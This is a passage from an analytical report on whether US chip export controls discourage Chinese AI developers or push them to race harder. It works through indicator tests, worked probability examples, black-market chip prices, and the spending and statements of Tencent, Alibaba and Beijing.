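| Spending when chips are available | Stays low | Rises above the old level | Returns to about the old level | Stays low for the old aim, high for the new one |
| Prices paid for scarce chips | Refuses to pay a premium | Pays a premium and tries to buy more than before | Pays a premium to fill the gap | Pays a premium only for chips that suit the new aim |
| Idle capacity | Leaves suitable chips unused | Very little | Very little | Chips are busy with other work |
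| Cash held back | Goes to shareholders or unrelated businesses | Very little, and the firm may borrow | Builds up, or goes on deposits for future chips | Goes to the new aim |
| Frontier training attempts | Stop, even with enough compute | Become larger or more frequent | Continue, but smaller or later | Become rarer |
| Hiring | Model researchers leave and the firm doesn't replace them | Research teams grow | Research teams stay about the same size | Moves to chip designers or application engineers |
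| Time horizon of investments | Short | Long, with losses accepted for years | Short-term fixes alongside the old long-term plans | Long in the new field |
| Use of relief from the controls | Leaves licences unused | Buys everything allowed and asks for more | Buys quickly until the gap closes | Buys selectively |
| Response to losing one source of chips | Does without | Replaces it and adds further sources | Looks for a replacement | Changes to work that needs fewer such chips |
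| Research on efficiency | Shrinks with the rest of the budget | Grows alongside spending on scale | Grows, to make the chips go further | Concentrates on cheaper products |

Most rows separate discouragement from the other responses fairly well. Escalation and supply constraint are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the firm wants more chips than it can get. The best evidence for telling them apart is whether the firm goes beyond its old plans in things the controls don't limit, such as hiring researchers or committing money for ten years.

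Some of these behaviours are also hard to observe. Companies rarely announce failed training runs, so the number of published models understates the number of attempts. Heuer advises analysts to look for what is missing as well as what is present. If discouragement were widespread, observers should find developers disbanding research teams or renting out good chips they no longer wanted.

Chips can sit idle for reasons other than giving up. AI Frontiers mentioned media reports in July 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, even though developers were complaining of shortages. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes idle Chinese data centres to speculative overbuilding and competition between governments within China. Many medium-sized centres also seem too unreliable to serve AI models at scale. Unused chips in a badly run provincial centre are therefore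 weak evidence about whether DeepSeek wants to train a larger model. A large cluster of recent Nvidia chips left unused by Alibaba would be much stronger evidence of discouragement.

AI Frontiers raises the possibility that the controls caused some of the chips to sit idle. The controls may have convinced China's leaders that data centres mattered, which would have led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons. It calls the evidence for this weak. But if this explanation is right, some of the idle chips are a result of China racing harder, even though they look like a sign of giving up.

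### The recovery test

The most direct way to learn how many chips a firm wants is to see how many it buys when they become available again. Suppose supply recovers from 40 to 80 units for the developer that wanted 100 before the control. It buys 60 if it now wants 60, and 80 if it wants either 100 or 150. A partial recovery identifies discouragement but doesn't separate escalation from supply constraint. Telling those two apart requires supply above 100. At 120, the developer buys 60 if it wants 60, 100 if it wants 100, and 120 if it wants 150.

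The test works only if the firm is free to buy. Brookings reported that Beijing's objections kept H200 sales at zero for months. During that time, sales figures alone would have suggested that the approved buyers had lost interest. Nvidia got some chips into China by September, but *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes small shipments on tightly controlled terms. Neither episode shows how much the companies would have bought if both governments had let them choose.

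Buyers must also expect the easing of export controls to last. A company that expects a new ban might stockpile chips, or it might decide that redesigning its software for Nvidia chips isn't worth the trouble if it could lose access to them again in six months.

A worked example shows how much the recovery test can add. The firm is invented, and all the probabilities are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks that discouragement and supply constraint are equally likely, and then learns that the firm has cut its spending on chips. If a discouraged firm would make such a cut with probability 0.80 and a constrained firm would too, the chance of discouragement is still 50%:

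(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.50

The cut is evidence against escalation if an escalating firm would be less likely to make it. But it doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations.

A year later supply returns, and the firm's purchases surge. Suppose a discouraged firm would do this with probability 0.05 and a constrained firm with probability 0.70. The chance that the firm was discouraged becomes

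(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.067

or about 7%. An observer who began at 80% for discouragement would end at 22%, so the surge would change even a sceptic's mind.

The absence of a surge is weaker evidence. The probability of seeing no surge is 0.95 if the firm was discouraged and 0.30 if it was constrained, because a constrained firm might meanwhile have run short of money or committed itself to Huawei's chips. Starting from even odds, seeing no surge raises the probability that the firm was discouraged to 76%.

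The result also depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a discouraged firm's chip purchases would surge. If such a firm might buy chips to resell at a profit, that probability could be 0.30, and the chance of discouragement after a surge would be 30%. It therefore matters whether the firm uses the new chips to train models, not only whether it buys them.

### The premium test

If a firm can't get all the chips it wants at the normal price, the most it will pay for another one shows how much it still wants them. Dealers told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the Chinese price of a server containing Nvidia's B300 chips had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). *倒卖B300* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caijing, gives quotes of more than 17 million yuan on 10 October. That is about $2.5 million, compared with about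 $550,000 in the United States. By late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

Asking prices are weak evidence of actual sales, though. Caijing followed a middleman who spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, and found that everyone he asked was also a middleman. In such a market, the same server may appear in dozens of offers at rising prices, and some of the servers on offer don't exist.

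Rental prices give a better comparison. Fang (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, reports that B300 rental prices in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December. In the United States they fell by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Anything that affects the chip's value everywhere, such as an upcoming newer model, should have moved both prices in the same direction. The gap suggests that Chinese customers who lost access to foreign data centres looked for chips at home. The comparison covers only a few weeks, but it is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest.

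The November rule restricted what data-centre operators outside China could sell to Chinese companies, so falling rental prices and unsold chips there are evidence about those companies' ability to buy, not their willingness. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, describes thousands of B300s that came up for sale after the rule, and says that sellers had intended them for data centres with Chinese customers. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026), Stan reports that operators were trying to find American tenants.

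Even a genuine premium doesn't show that buyers are racing harder. Prices rise when supply shrinks, even if demand stays the same, and the United States was cracking down on smuggling during these months. When few servers are available, a handful of keen buyers can also keep the price high after many others have given up. Buyers may also want the chips to serve customers rather than to build the best model. Identifying escalation would require knowing how many chips people bought and what they used them for, and nobody publishes that information for a black market.

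### The substitution test

A firm that puts less effort into one activity may have moved that effort to another. Money moved from the AI budget to shareholders suggests discouragement, while money moved to chip designers suggests redirection. If the money sits in deposits with chip suppliers, the firm is probably waiting for supply.

AsiaOne's report gives some early signs. Alibaba and ByteDance both plan to spend more on chips of their own design, and Tencent may send more money to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. These plans look like redirection, but they could run into a shortage too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers, and SMIC, the main domestic alternative, has faced limits on expanding its output. If these budgets go unspent in 2027, the companies won't necessarily have changed their minds.

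The test is less clear when the new activity serves the old aim. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects production at T-Head, the company's chip unit, to increase in 2027 or 2028, and says this will give Alibaba more control over how fast it develops models (Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). If so, spending on chips now would also help Alibaba develop models later. An observer would have to wait two or three years to learn whether Alibaba had left the race for the best models or was preparing to rejoin it.

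### Results don't measure effort

The gap between Chinese and American models, which people often use to judge the controls, depends on what both sides do. Suppose a Chinese lab increases its training compute by 50% a year while an American lab doubles its own. The Chinese lab falls further behind even though it is trying harder each year. If the American lab then stopped adding compute, the gap would shrink even if the Chinese lab kept growing at the same rate.

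The gap also depends on skill and copying. When DeepSeek's models appeared to match American ones at low cost in January 2025, Brookings suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to innovate. That was a reasonable hypothesis, but a good model doesn't show that its developers worked harder than they otherwise would have. With more chips, they might have found the same methods sooner, because they could have run more experiments. Later Brookings commentary adds that distillation may explain part of the performance of Chinese models, though probably not all of it. If American companies block distillation, Chinese models could fall behind even if their developers have as many chips and work as hard as before.

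Measuring China's total effort causes a similar problem. Since the controls hurt start-ups but bring customers to domestic chipmakers, the two may respond in opposite directions. If a start-up cuts its spending by 1 billion yuan and a chipmaker raises its own by the same amount, the national total stays the same even though both have changed course. The table of indicators therefore needs a separate reading for each actor.

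### What interested parties say

Heuer illustrates his method by asking whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his sample table, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement about this, because Saddam could have promised retaliation and done nothing, or denied any such plan and then retaliated. We can likewise ask whether someone making a statement about chips would have said the same thing if the facts were different.

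Official Chinese statements often don't show whether China is giving up or racing harder. According to Caijing, China's commerce ministry said in July 2025 that suppression and containment lead nowhere and that cooperation is the right path. The ministry would have had reason to say this whether Chinese firms were thriving or giving up.

Chip sellers have customers, investors and governments to persuade. After the November rule, Nvidia executive Colette Kress said she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, and strong demand elsewhere wouldn't show what Chinese firms wanted. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that his worries about the lack of domestic chips had eased, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies toward 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export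 Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). Huawei benefits if Beijing believes this and keeps supporting domestic suppliers. CSIS still thinks people should take the prediction seriously, and it is at least easy to check because it gives a number and a date.

Executives' statements are more credible when they go against the company's interests. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted to analysts that the company's next model would take longer to train, which is unwelcome news for shareholders. But a foreign government is also easy to blame for a delay with other causes. Wu told analysts that T-Head's current chips could already be used to train very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so this claim deserves more skepticism than Lau's until Alibaba trains a leading model on those chips.

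Advocates of controls have their own incentives. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the black market proves the controls are having an effect. High markups on smuggled chips are good evidence of scarcity. But if smuggling had disappeared, an advocate could have called that a success too, so the existence of a black market can't settle whether the policy works.

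The same evidence may also reach readers several times. FDD and David Feith of the Hudson Institute both support their case with Chinese technology leaders' complaints about a lack of chips, and AI Frontiers quotes one from DeepSeek's founder. Several articles that repeat one interview count as one piece of evidence. In the example of the invented firm, an observer who counted the same surge twice after reading about it in two newspapers would put the chance of discouragement at 0.5% instead of 7%.

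## What do the spending and training decisions of Chinese AI firms show?

Tencent and Alibaba publish quarterly accounts and then take analysts' questions, so outsiders know more about their decisions than about those of most other Chinese developers. Tencent is especially useful for the recovery test because its spending fell and then recovered. Its capital expenditure was 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), up 527%.

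### Why Tencent spent so little in 2025

Tencent's managers told analysts that capital expenditure fell because of a change in the supply of AI chips, not a change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. The timing fits their explanation, since spending dropped from about 27 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.1 billion in the second, when Washington blocked sales of the H20, and dropped again in the third.

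Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company was keeping scarce chips for itself instead of renting them to cloud customers, and that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage (DealStreetAsia, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). A company that had lost interest in AI would have little reason to turn away paying customers. Tencent also spent a record 22.8 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter (Song, *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*). Export controls don't stop a firm from hiring researchers, so a constrained firm might well raise this budget while buying fewer chips. But the budget also covers games and advertising, so it is only modest evidence about Tencent's work on AI models.

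Lau's remarks on the same call weaken the supply explanation. When an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too cautiously, Lau replied that it had enough chips for its own use (Sun, in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). If so, the shortage was holding back Tencent's cloud business but not the training of Hunyuan, its family of AI models. Lau may have wanted to reassure investors. Still, a developer trying to overtake the American leaders would probably have found a use for more chips.

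The other weakness is that Alibaba faced the same controls and spent far more. Its capital expenditure in that quarter was about 31.5 billion yuan, calculated from figures it published a year later. Alibaba designs some of its own chips, so the two firms' supplies weren't identical, but the gap in spending suggests that a more determined buyer could have found more to spend money on.

KrASIA attributes the difference between Tencent and Alibaba to their main businesses. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, has no serious challenger in China, while Alibaba's share of Chinese e-commerce fell from nearly 85% in 2015 to under 40% in 2024, so Alibaba needed a new source of growth more urgently. On this account, Tencent was partly short of chips and partly cautious about the returns. That caution may have nothing to do with the American lead, though outsiders could read it as discouragement.

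### What the 2026 money bought

The 527% increase is partly due to an unusually low quarter in 2025. Capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was 166.2 billion yuan, up 179% from 59.6 billion a year earlier, according to Tencent's results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026). Payments for capital expenditure in the third quarter were 65.1 billion yuan, up 226% (DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革*).

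Capital expenditure also leaves out Tencent's very large prepayments for compute. Tencent counts these in its operating cash flow, as the Chinese technology columnist Wei Xi (2026) explains in *小微日活3000万*. It reports free cash flow both with and without the prepayments, so their size is the difference between the two figures.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Compute prepayments (billion yuan) | Net cash at end of quarter (billion yuan) |
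|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 13.0 | – | 102.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | 31.9 | – | 146.9 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 58.2 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 81.4 | 86.0 | −13.7 |

In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent spent a combined total of about 151 billion yuan on capital expenditure and compute prepayments, almost three-quarters of its revenue. The first-quarter figure for capital expenditure comes from Telecompaper's *Tencent records negative free cash in Q2 after surge in AI capex*.

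What Tencent bought is harder to tell, because it defines capital expenditure to include land, offices and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres. In August, its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the top priority was to train larger and better Hunyuan models over the following months (Huang (2026), in *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局*). Running models for users came second, mainly for WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work that Tencent launched in March. Tencent executives also expected the company to have plenty of chips by the end of the year, including GPUs (the general type that Nvidia sells) and more specialised designs (Zheng (2026), in *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建"全新的腾讯"*).

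Tencent apparently spent some of the money on compute abroad. After the November rule, Mitchell said the company was leaving some contracts it had already paid for because of the recent changes, and that refunds might exceed new prepayments in some future quarters. Lau said the rule had reduced the advanced compute available to Chinese companies overseas, whether they rented it or built it themselves (Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*). Tencent was also adding Chinese chips, but neither executive gave the proportions.

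Higher prices also used up part of the budget. Lau said equipment was expensive in 2026, would stay expensive in 2027 and should become much cheaper in 2028. Tencent's compute has therefore probably grown less than its spending.

### More than catching up

A surge like this is strong evidence against discouragement unless the firm bought the chips to resell, which is a real possibility here. Lau told analysts in August that Tencent could have made a profit of more than 30% by selling compute it had ordered a few months earlier. He argued that this protected shareholders, because Tencent could rent out its data centres if its own AI business failed.

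Tencent did use its compute to train models, though. It rebuilt its training systems in February, then released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the finished version in July. It released a preview of Hy4 in late August and the finished version on 4 November. Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard, when it came out. These releases make it unlikely that Tencent had given up on developing models.

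Tencent also started renting more compute to others in the autumn, after saying in August that its own models and applications came first. Cloud revenue growth rose from 21% in the second quarter to 35% in the third, and revenue from renting out GPUs rose by more than 30% in a single quarter. Wei Xi suggests that investors were worried about returns and more efficient software had freed some capacity. Ordinary commerce seems a better explanation for the rentals than a loss of interest in training, because Tencent was still buying many more good chips at the time.

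The surge also looks too large to be explained by the end of a supply constraint alone. According to KrASIA, analysts took Tencent's original plan for 2025 to mean about 90 billion yuan of capital expenditure. Tencent later said that it would spend less than planned but more than the 76.8 billion it spent in 2024, so its missed purchases in 2025 came to roughly 13 billion yuan at most. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 107 billion yuan more than in the same months of 2025. Making up for missed purchases therefore explains perhaps an eighth of the increase. The controls may also have lowered the original plan, in which case Tencent had more missed purchases to make up.

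Tencent's other financial moves also look like escalation. It went from net cash to net debt within six months, and its total borrowing rose from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380 billion. It cut share buybacks to about HK$7 billion in the third quarter. Its research and development spending grew by 42%, while marketing spending grew by 6%. Its new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 8.8 billion in the first.

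All this shows greater effort, but escalation as defined here also requires that the firm is responding to being behind or restricted. Commercial demand could explain a lot of the effort. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by November and annualised revenue of more than $500 million, based on the previous seven days. That week was unusually favourable because Tencent had just released Hy4 and was ending a free trial. Even so, $500 million a year is only about 3.3 billion yuan, compared with capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in one quarter, so Tencent is clearly betting on much larger revenue later.

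Tencent may also have been thinking more about Alibaba than about the United States. KrASIA observed in 2025 that Tencent had to narrow the gap between its Hunyuan models and Alibaba's Qwen models. A firm trailing a domestic rival would raise its spending with or without export controls.

Tencent has cut back on one AI product, its consumer chatbot Yuanbao, which gives some idea of what discouragement looks like. Lau said in November that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected and that Tencent had greatly reduced its spending on it. Tencent no longer tries to attract more users to Yuanbao. A lack of chips is an unlikely reason, because Tencent made this choice during the largest expansion of compute shown in its recent accounts. It has not cut back on Hunyuan in a similar way.

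None of the spending up to September can be a response to the November rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security filed almost seven weeks after the quarter ended. Tencent might have sped up its spending because it expected such a rule, but in August its executives cited models, users and returns as their reasons.

Tencent's spending may well fall in 2028 without a change in strategy, because the company described such a plan before the rule existed. Lau said in August that Tencent would concentrate this investment in 2026 and 2027. In November, Mitchell expected it to stay around its peak through 2027 and then probably decline.

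### Alibaba's call of 19 November

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked about both cutting back and expanding in the same call. In September, he had announced a goal of having data centres worldwide that could draw more than 20 gigawatts of electricity by 2032. On the call, he said that Alibaba might have to lower this goal and that its capital expenditure plans would be affected, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). He also expected cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% next year, then return to 50% or more in 2028.

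Wu attributed the possible cut to large changes in compute policy in different regions, and promised to invest more actively in Chinese compute and its supply chain (TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). The target was global, and the November rule makes it harder to supply data centres abroad that would serve a Chinese company. Wu also told analysts that demand for compute still exceeded supply. A discouraged company would lower its target, but so would one with too little compute to serve all its customers, whatever it thought of its chances against American developers.

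The expected slowdown is also mild. At 30% annual growth, a cloud business that earned 61 billion yuan in the latest quarter would earn about 79 billion in the same quarter a year later. The Japanese bank Mizuho described the effect as a delay and slightly raised its target price for the shares, partly because scarce compute might support cloud prices and profit margins.

Reports differ on whether Alibaba's heaviest spending is over. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports Wu as saying that the company is moving past its heaviest investment in AI infrastructure. TMTPost reports that the largest phase of sustained investment will be in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, increases production. ifeng Finance's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), which draws on a transcript of the call compiled by the Singju Post, gives the same dates.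 It adds that Wu doesn't expect the group's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

The later dates are better supported because two reports give them, one of which drew on a transcript, and it would be odd for cash flow to stay negative until late 2028 if the heaviest spending had already ended. Yicai Global also reports that Wu expects much better profit margins by 2028, so it may have confused his description of that year with his description of the present. The dates matter because "past the heaviest investment" would suggest that the company is easing off rather than still approaching its heaviest spending.

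Alibaba's capital expenditure could still peak in 2027 and 2028, but at a lower level than previously planned. Wu's remarks don't include a new total, so nobody can yet say how much lower the peak would be.

Wu's plans for the new chips are more informative. He expects T-Head to supply most of Alibaba's additional AI chips after 2027, and he said its best chips would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to a few close partners. The company will also buy other Chinese chips to run models. If Alibaba had given up on frontier models, it would make more sense to rent the best chips to cloud customers, who are short of them.

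Alibaba is also still training very large models. Its latest, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training (Yang (2026), in *阿里2027财年第二季度财报*). About four years of earlier controls had therefore not persuaded Alibaba to stop training such models. Qwen4-Max is not evidence of how the company will respond to the November rule, because Alibaba must have trained it before then.

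Reports differ slightly on what Wu said T-Head's chips can do. Ganglani quotes him as saying the current chips can already support training ultra-large models. Yicai Global reports him saying that Alibaba is using its chips to train the next Qwen model and expects them to fully support training on that scale by the first quarter of 2027. The later date coincides with mass production of T-Head's new V900 chip, so it seems the safer one to rely on.

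Alibaba can pay for this for now. It raised about HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August, and held 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September. But in the third quarter it had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan, partly because of 50.5 billion in capital expenditure, and the unit that develops its models and AI applications lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba's shares had also fallen about 43% since the start of the year. If the company cuts spending in 2028, the possible causes will include impatient investors as well as a shortage of chips and discouragement.

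### Training is delayed, but inference continues

Tencent's executives clearly distinguished training models from inference (running finished models for users). Training the next Hunyuan model will take longer because of the rule, but Mitchell saw no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs inference. Tencent could run inference efficiently on what he called a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

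The distinction makes technical sense. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so slow chips or connections delay the whole job. For inference, a company can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips that don't need to communicate with each other. Software improvements also help. Mitchell said that Chinese chips now produce far more output than Tencent expected a year ago, and Hy4 Flash, the smaller version of the new model, costs 95% less than Hy4.

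This split is some of the best evidence for a supply constraint. Tencent expects delays in training, which needs the best chips, but no trouble in serving users, which Chinese chips can handle. Tencent had also named training as its top priority three months earlier, Lau presented the delay as bad news, and the change came immediately after supply was restricted. These facts count against the other possible explanation, that Tencent was discouraged and chose to train less and concentrate on serving users because that earns money.

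This evidence is still early. Tencent held its call two days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule, and it had a clear interest in telling shareholders that current revenue was safe. Alibaba was less confident about its cloud business. The difference may come from their customers, because a cloud provider that rents compute to other developers for training is more exposed than one that mostly runs finished models. The claim that inference is unaffected is about Tencent and doesn't hold for the whole Chinese industry.

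The delay will be hard to measure. Wei Xi counts a major Hunyuan release every two months since February, including both previews and finished versions, and says the market had expected Hy5 around the end of the year. The previews of Hy3 and Hy4 came out four months apart, and at that pace a preview of Hy5 would have appeared in late December. A release in spring 2027 would be late by that standard, but the delay would be too short to show that chips caused it.

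Tencent's priorities could still change if inference runs smoothly for a long time while training doesn't. Lau said in August that the company would add compute for inference only when it was sure of a good return. If inference keeps earning money while a chip shortage delays the next Hunyuan model, managers may find spending on inference easier to justify than spending on training. The shortage could gradually shift Tencent's resources toward inference, even if nobody ever decided to stop competing.

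### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance and DeepSeek are private and don't publish quarterly accounts as Tencent and Alibaba do. ByteDance's plan to move part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips doesn't show whether it wants more compute or less. KrASIA described ByteDance in 2025 as more restrained than Alibaba in its infrastructure spending, which suggests Tencent's caution that year was not unusual.

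The best evidence about DeepSeek is its wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. A company that waits that long probably still wants them, but an order doesn't show whether DeepSeek plans to train a larger model or serve more users. The wait and its founder's 2024 complaint about the chip ban both suggest a supply constraint, but neither helps much in judging whether DeepSeek is now trying harder than it would have without the controls.

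### What company leaders say about catching up

Discouragement depends on what managers believe about their chances, so their assessments should be relevant. Lau said in August that Tencent would gradually approach and eventually match the industry's best models. In November, he said that the new restrictions set everyone in China back and would slow AI development, but that the domestic supply chain would catch up (Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026)). He also predicted that US controls would speed up the development of China's chip industry. Wu said that Alibaba's progress with domestic compute had already exceeded its expectations.

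Neither man gave a probability or a date for matching the best American models. Both run listed companies whose shareholders are paying for the attempt, so they could hardly have called it hopeless, and their optimism is weak evidence against discouragement. When they admitted delays, they were talking about chips and timing, not about being less willing to try.

Tencent is building an AI assistant called Xiaowei into WeChat. When an analyst compared it with Muse, Meta's personal agent, Lau agreed that Xiaowei was weaker and said this was deliberate. Tencent wants to offer an adequate assistant to all 1.4 billion WeChat users first, then improve it as compute becomes more efficient. Lau expected Xiaowei to be as strong as Muse in a year to 18 months.

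If he meant Muse as it is now, he was describing a lag of 12 to 18 months. Meta will presumably improve Muse in the meantime, so Tencent could meet his forecast and still be behind. Tencent's case also shows that a firm can accept having a less capable model for reasons of its own. Serving 1.4 billion people with a very large model would be extremely expensive even with unlimited access to Nvidia chips. Tencent chose to reach more people first, but an observer who saw only a weak assistant might conclude that the company had given up or couldn't get the chips.

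Domestic chips are still a long way from catching up. By the Institute for Progress estimates given earlier, Huawei's production of AI chips in 2026 amounts to between 1% and 2.5% of the American total. T-Head and other Chinese designers add to that, and inference needs fewer chips than it did, but a gap this large is consistent with Lau's warning about training.

If Tencent gets refunds on the contracts it is leaving, it will soon have to choose whether to spend the money on Chinese chips, hold it until foreign compute becomes available again or return it to shareholders. Outsiders will be able to observe that choice. A large increase in share buybacks while Hunyuan still needed chips would be the first strong sign of discouragement in Tencent's accounts.

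## What do Beijing's own choices reveal about its aims?

Chinese technology companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get, but since 2025 their government has blocked many of the sales that Washington allows. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so this stock would add more than a fifth to the estimates of China's total compute.

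The stock probably also exceeds a year of Huawei's output. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H200 in the number formats common in training, so even the top estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 160,000 B300-equivalents, equals about 400,000 H200s.

Beijing may have turned down this much compute because it has lost interest in the AI race, or because it wants something else more, such as a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

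### How Beijing turned the chips away

The first chip Beijing refused was Nvidia's H20, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had rushed to buy in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. When the US Commerce Department agreed in July to license it again, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Nvidia then sold none and stopped making it, according to Brookings.

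At first the H200 did no better. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved licences for more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). President Trump said in May that China had bought no H200s "because they chose not to".

Beijing relaxed its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies had to say how many they needed and why, and explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. They might get fewer than 200,000 in total, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwells. The H200s were for training models, and officials wanted companies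 to favour Chinese chips for inference.

Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in mid-July that the quantity of H200s delivered to China was "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000, though each had a US licence for up to 100,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that China's main planning agency had to approve every purchase. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

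Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason for stopping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales can't have included most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread across all of them is only $4,000 a chip.

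Beijing was more generous with a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow the company to export, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card for high-end professional computers. In September China's industry ministry asked companies about their plans to buy the card and told some it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards, worth over $35 billion at sticker price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

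So Beijing moved from a near-total block to quotas. Any explanation of its conduct has to cover the exceptions as well as the refusals.

### A long-run bet on Chinese chips

Brookings thinks Beijing is accepting weaker models now to get better chips later, and compares this with its treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, officials refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although China UnionPay, the local network, was worse. Merchants put up with poorer service while UnionPay improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over the exclusion in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic transaction there until 2024. By then, UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals.

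Software is the main reason the same approach might work for chips. Companies have written their programs for Nvidia's chips and must rework them for Huawei's. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases would give Chinese cloud providers less reason to do that work. The terms Beijing set in July fit this explanation well. They allowed imports for training, where Chinese chips can't yet match the H200, and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference, where those chips are good enough.

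Chinese chipmakers are already selling almost everything they can make, so imported H200s would take few sales from Huawei today. Blocking them makes sense only if officials are thinking about orders and software several years from now.

The comparison with UnionPay also has a weakness. UnionPay needed time and customers, and a closed market gave it both. SMIC has plenty of customers, but US controls on manufacturing equipment limit how much it can produce, and keeping Nvidia out doesn't get SMIC more equipment. At most, the guaranteed market makes investors and suppliers more willing to pay for Chinese substitutes.

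An exception for the RTX Pro 5500 is harder to explain as protection for Chinese chipmakers. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports that Chinese companies were short of compute for their chatbots and agents. So they probably wanted the cards mainly for inference, the market Beijing had wanted to keep for Chinese chips. Perhaps the shortage had become serious enough by September for officials to make an exception for a weaker product.

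If the long-run bet is the right explanation, the state is shifting effort from models to chips and isn't discouraged about AI in general. A government that expected to fail would have little reason to accept worse models now to get better chips later.

### Fear of dependence and of hidden functions

Beijing has also said that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, because a hidden function might let an outsider disable them or extract data. If this were the main concern, officials probably would not plan to admit millions of other Nvidia cards or let ByteDance and Tencent install H200s on the mainland. A security warning is also a convenient way to justify a trade barrier, so the official explanation is limited evidence of Beijing's aims.

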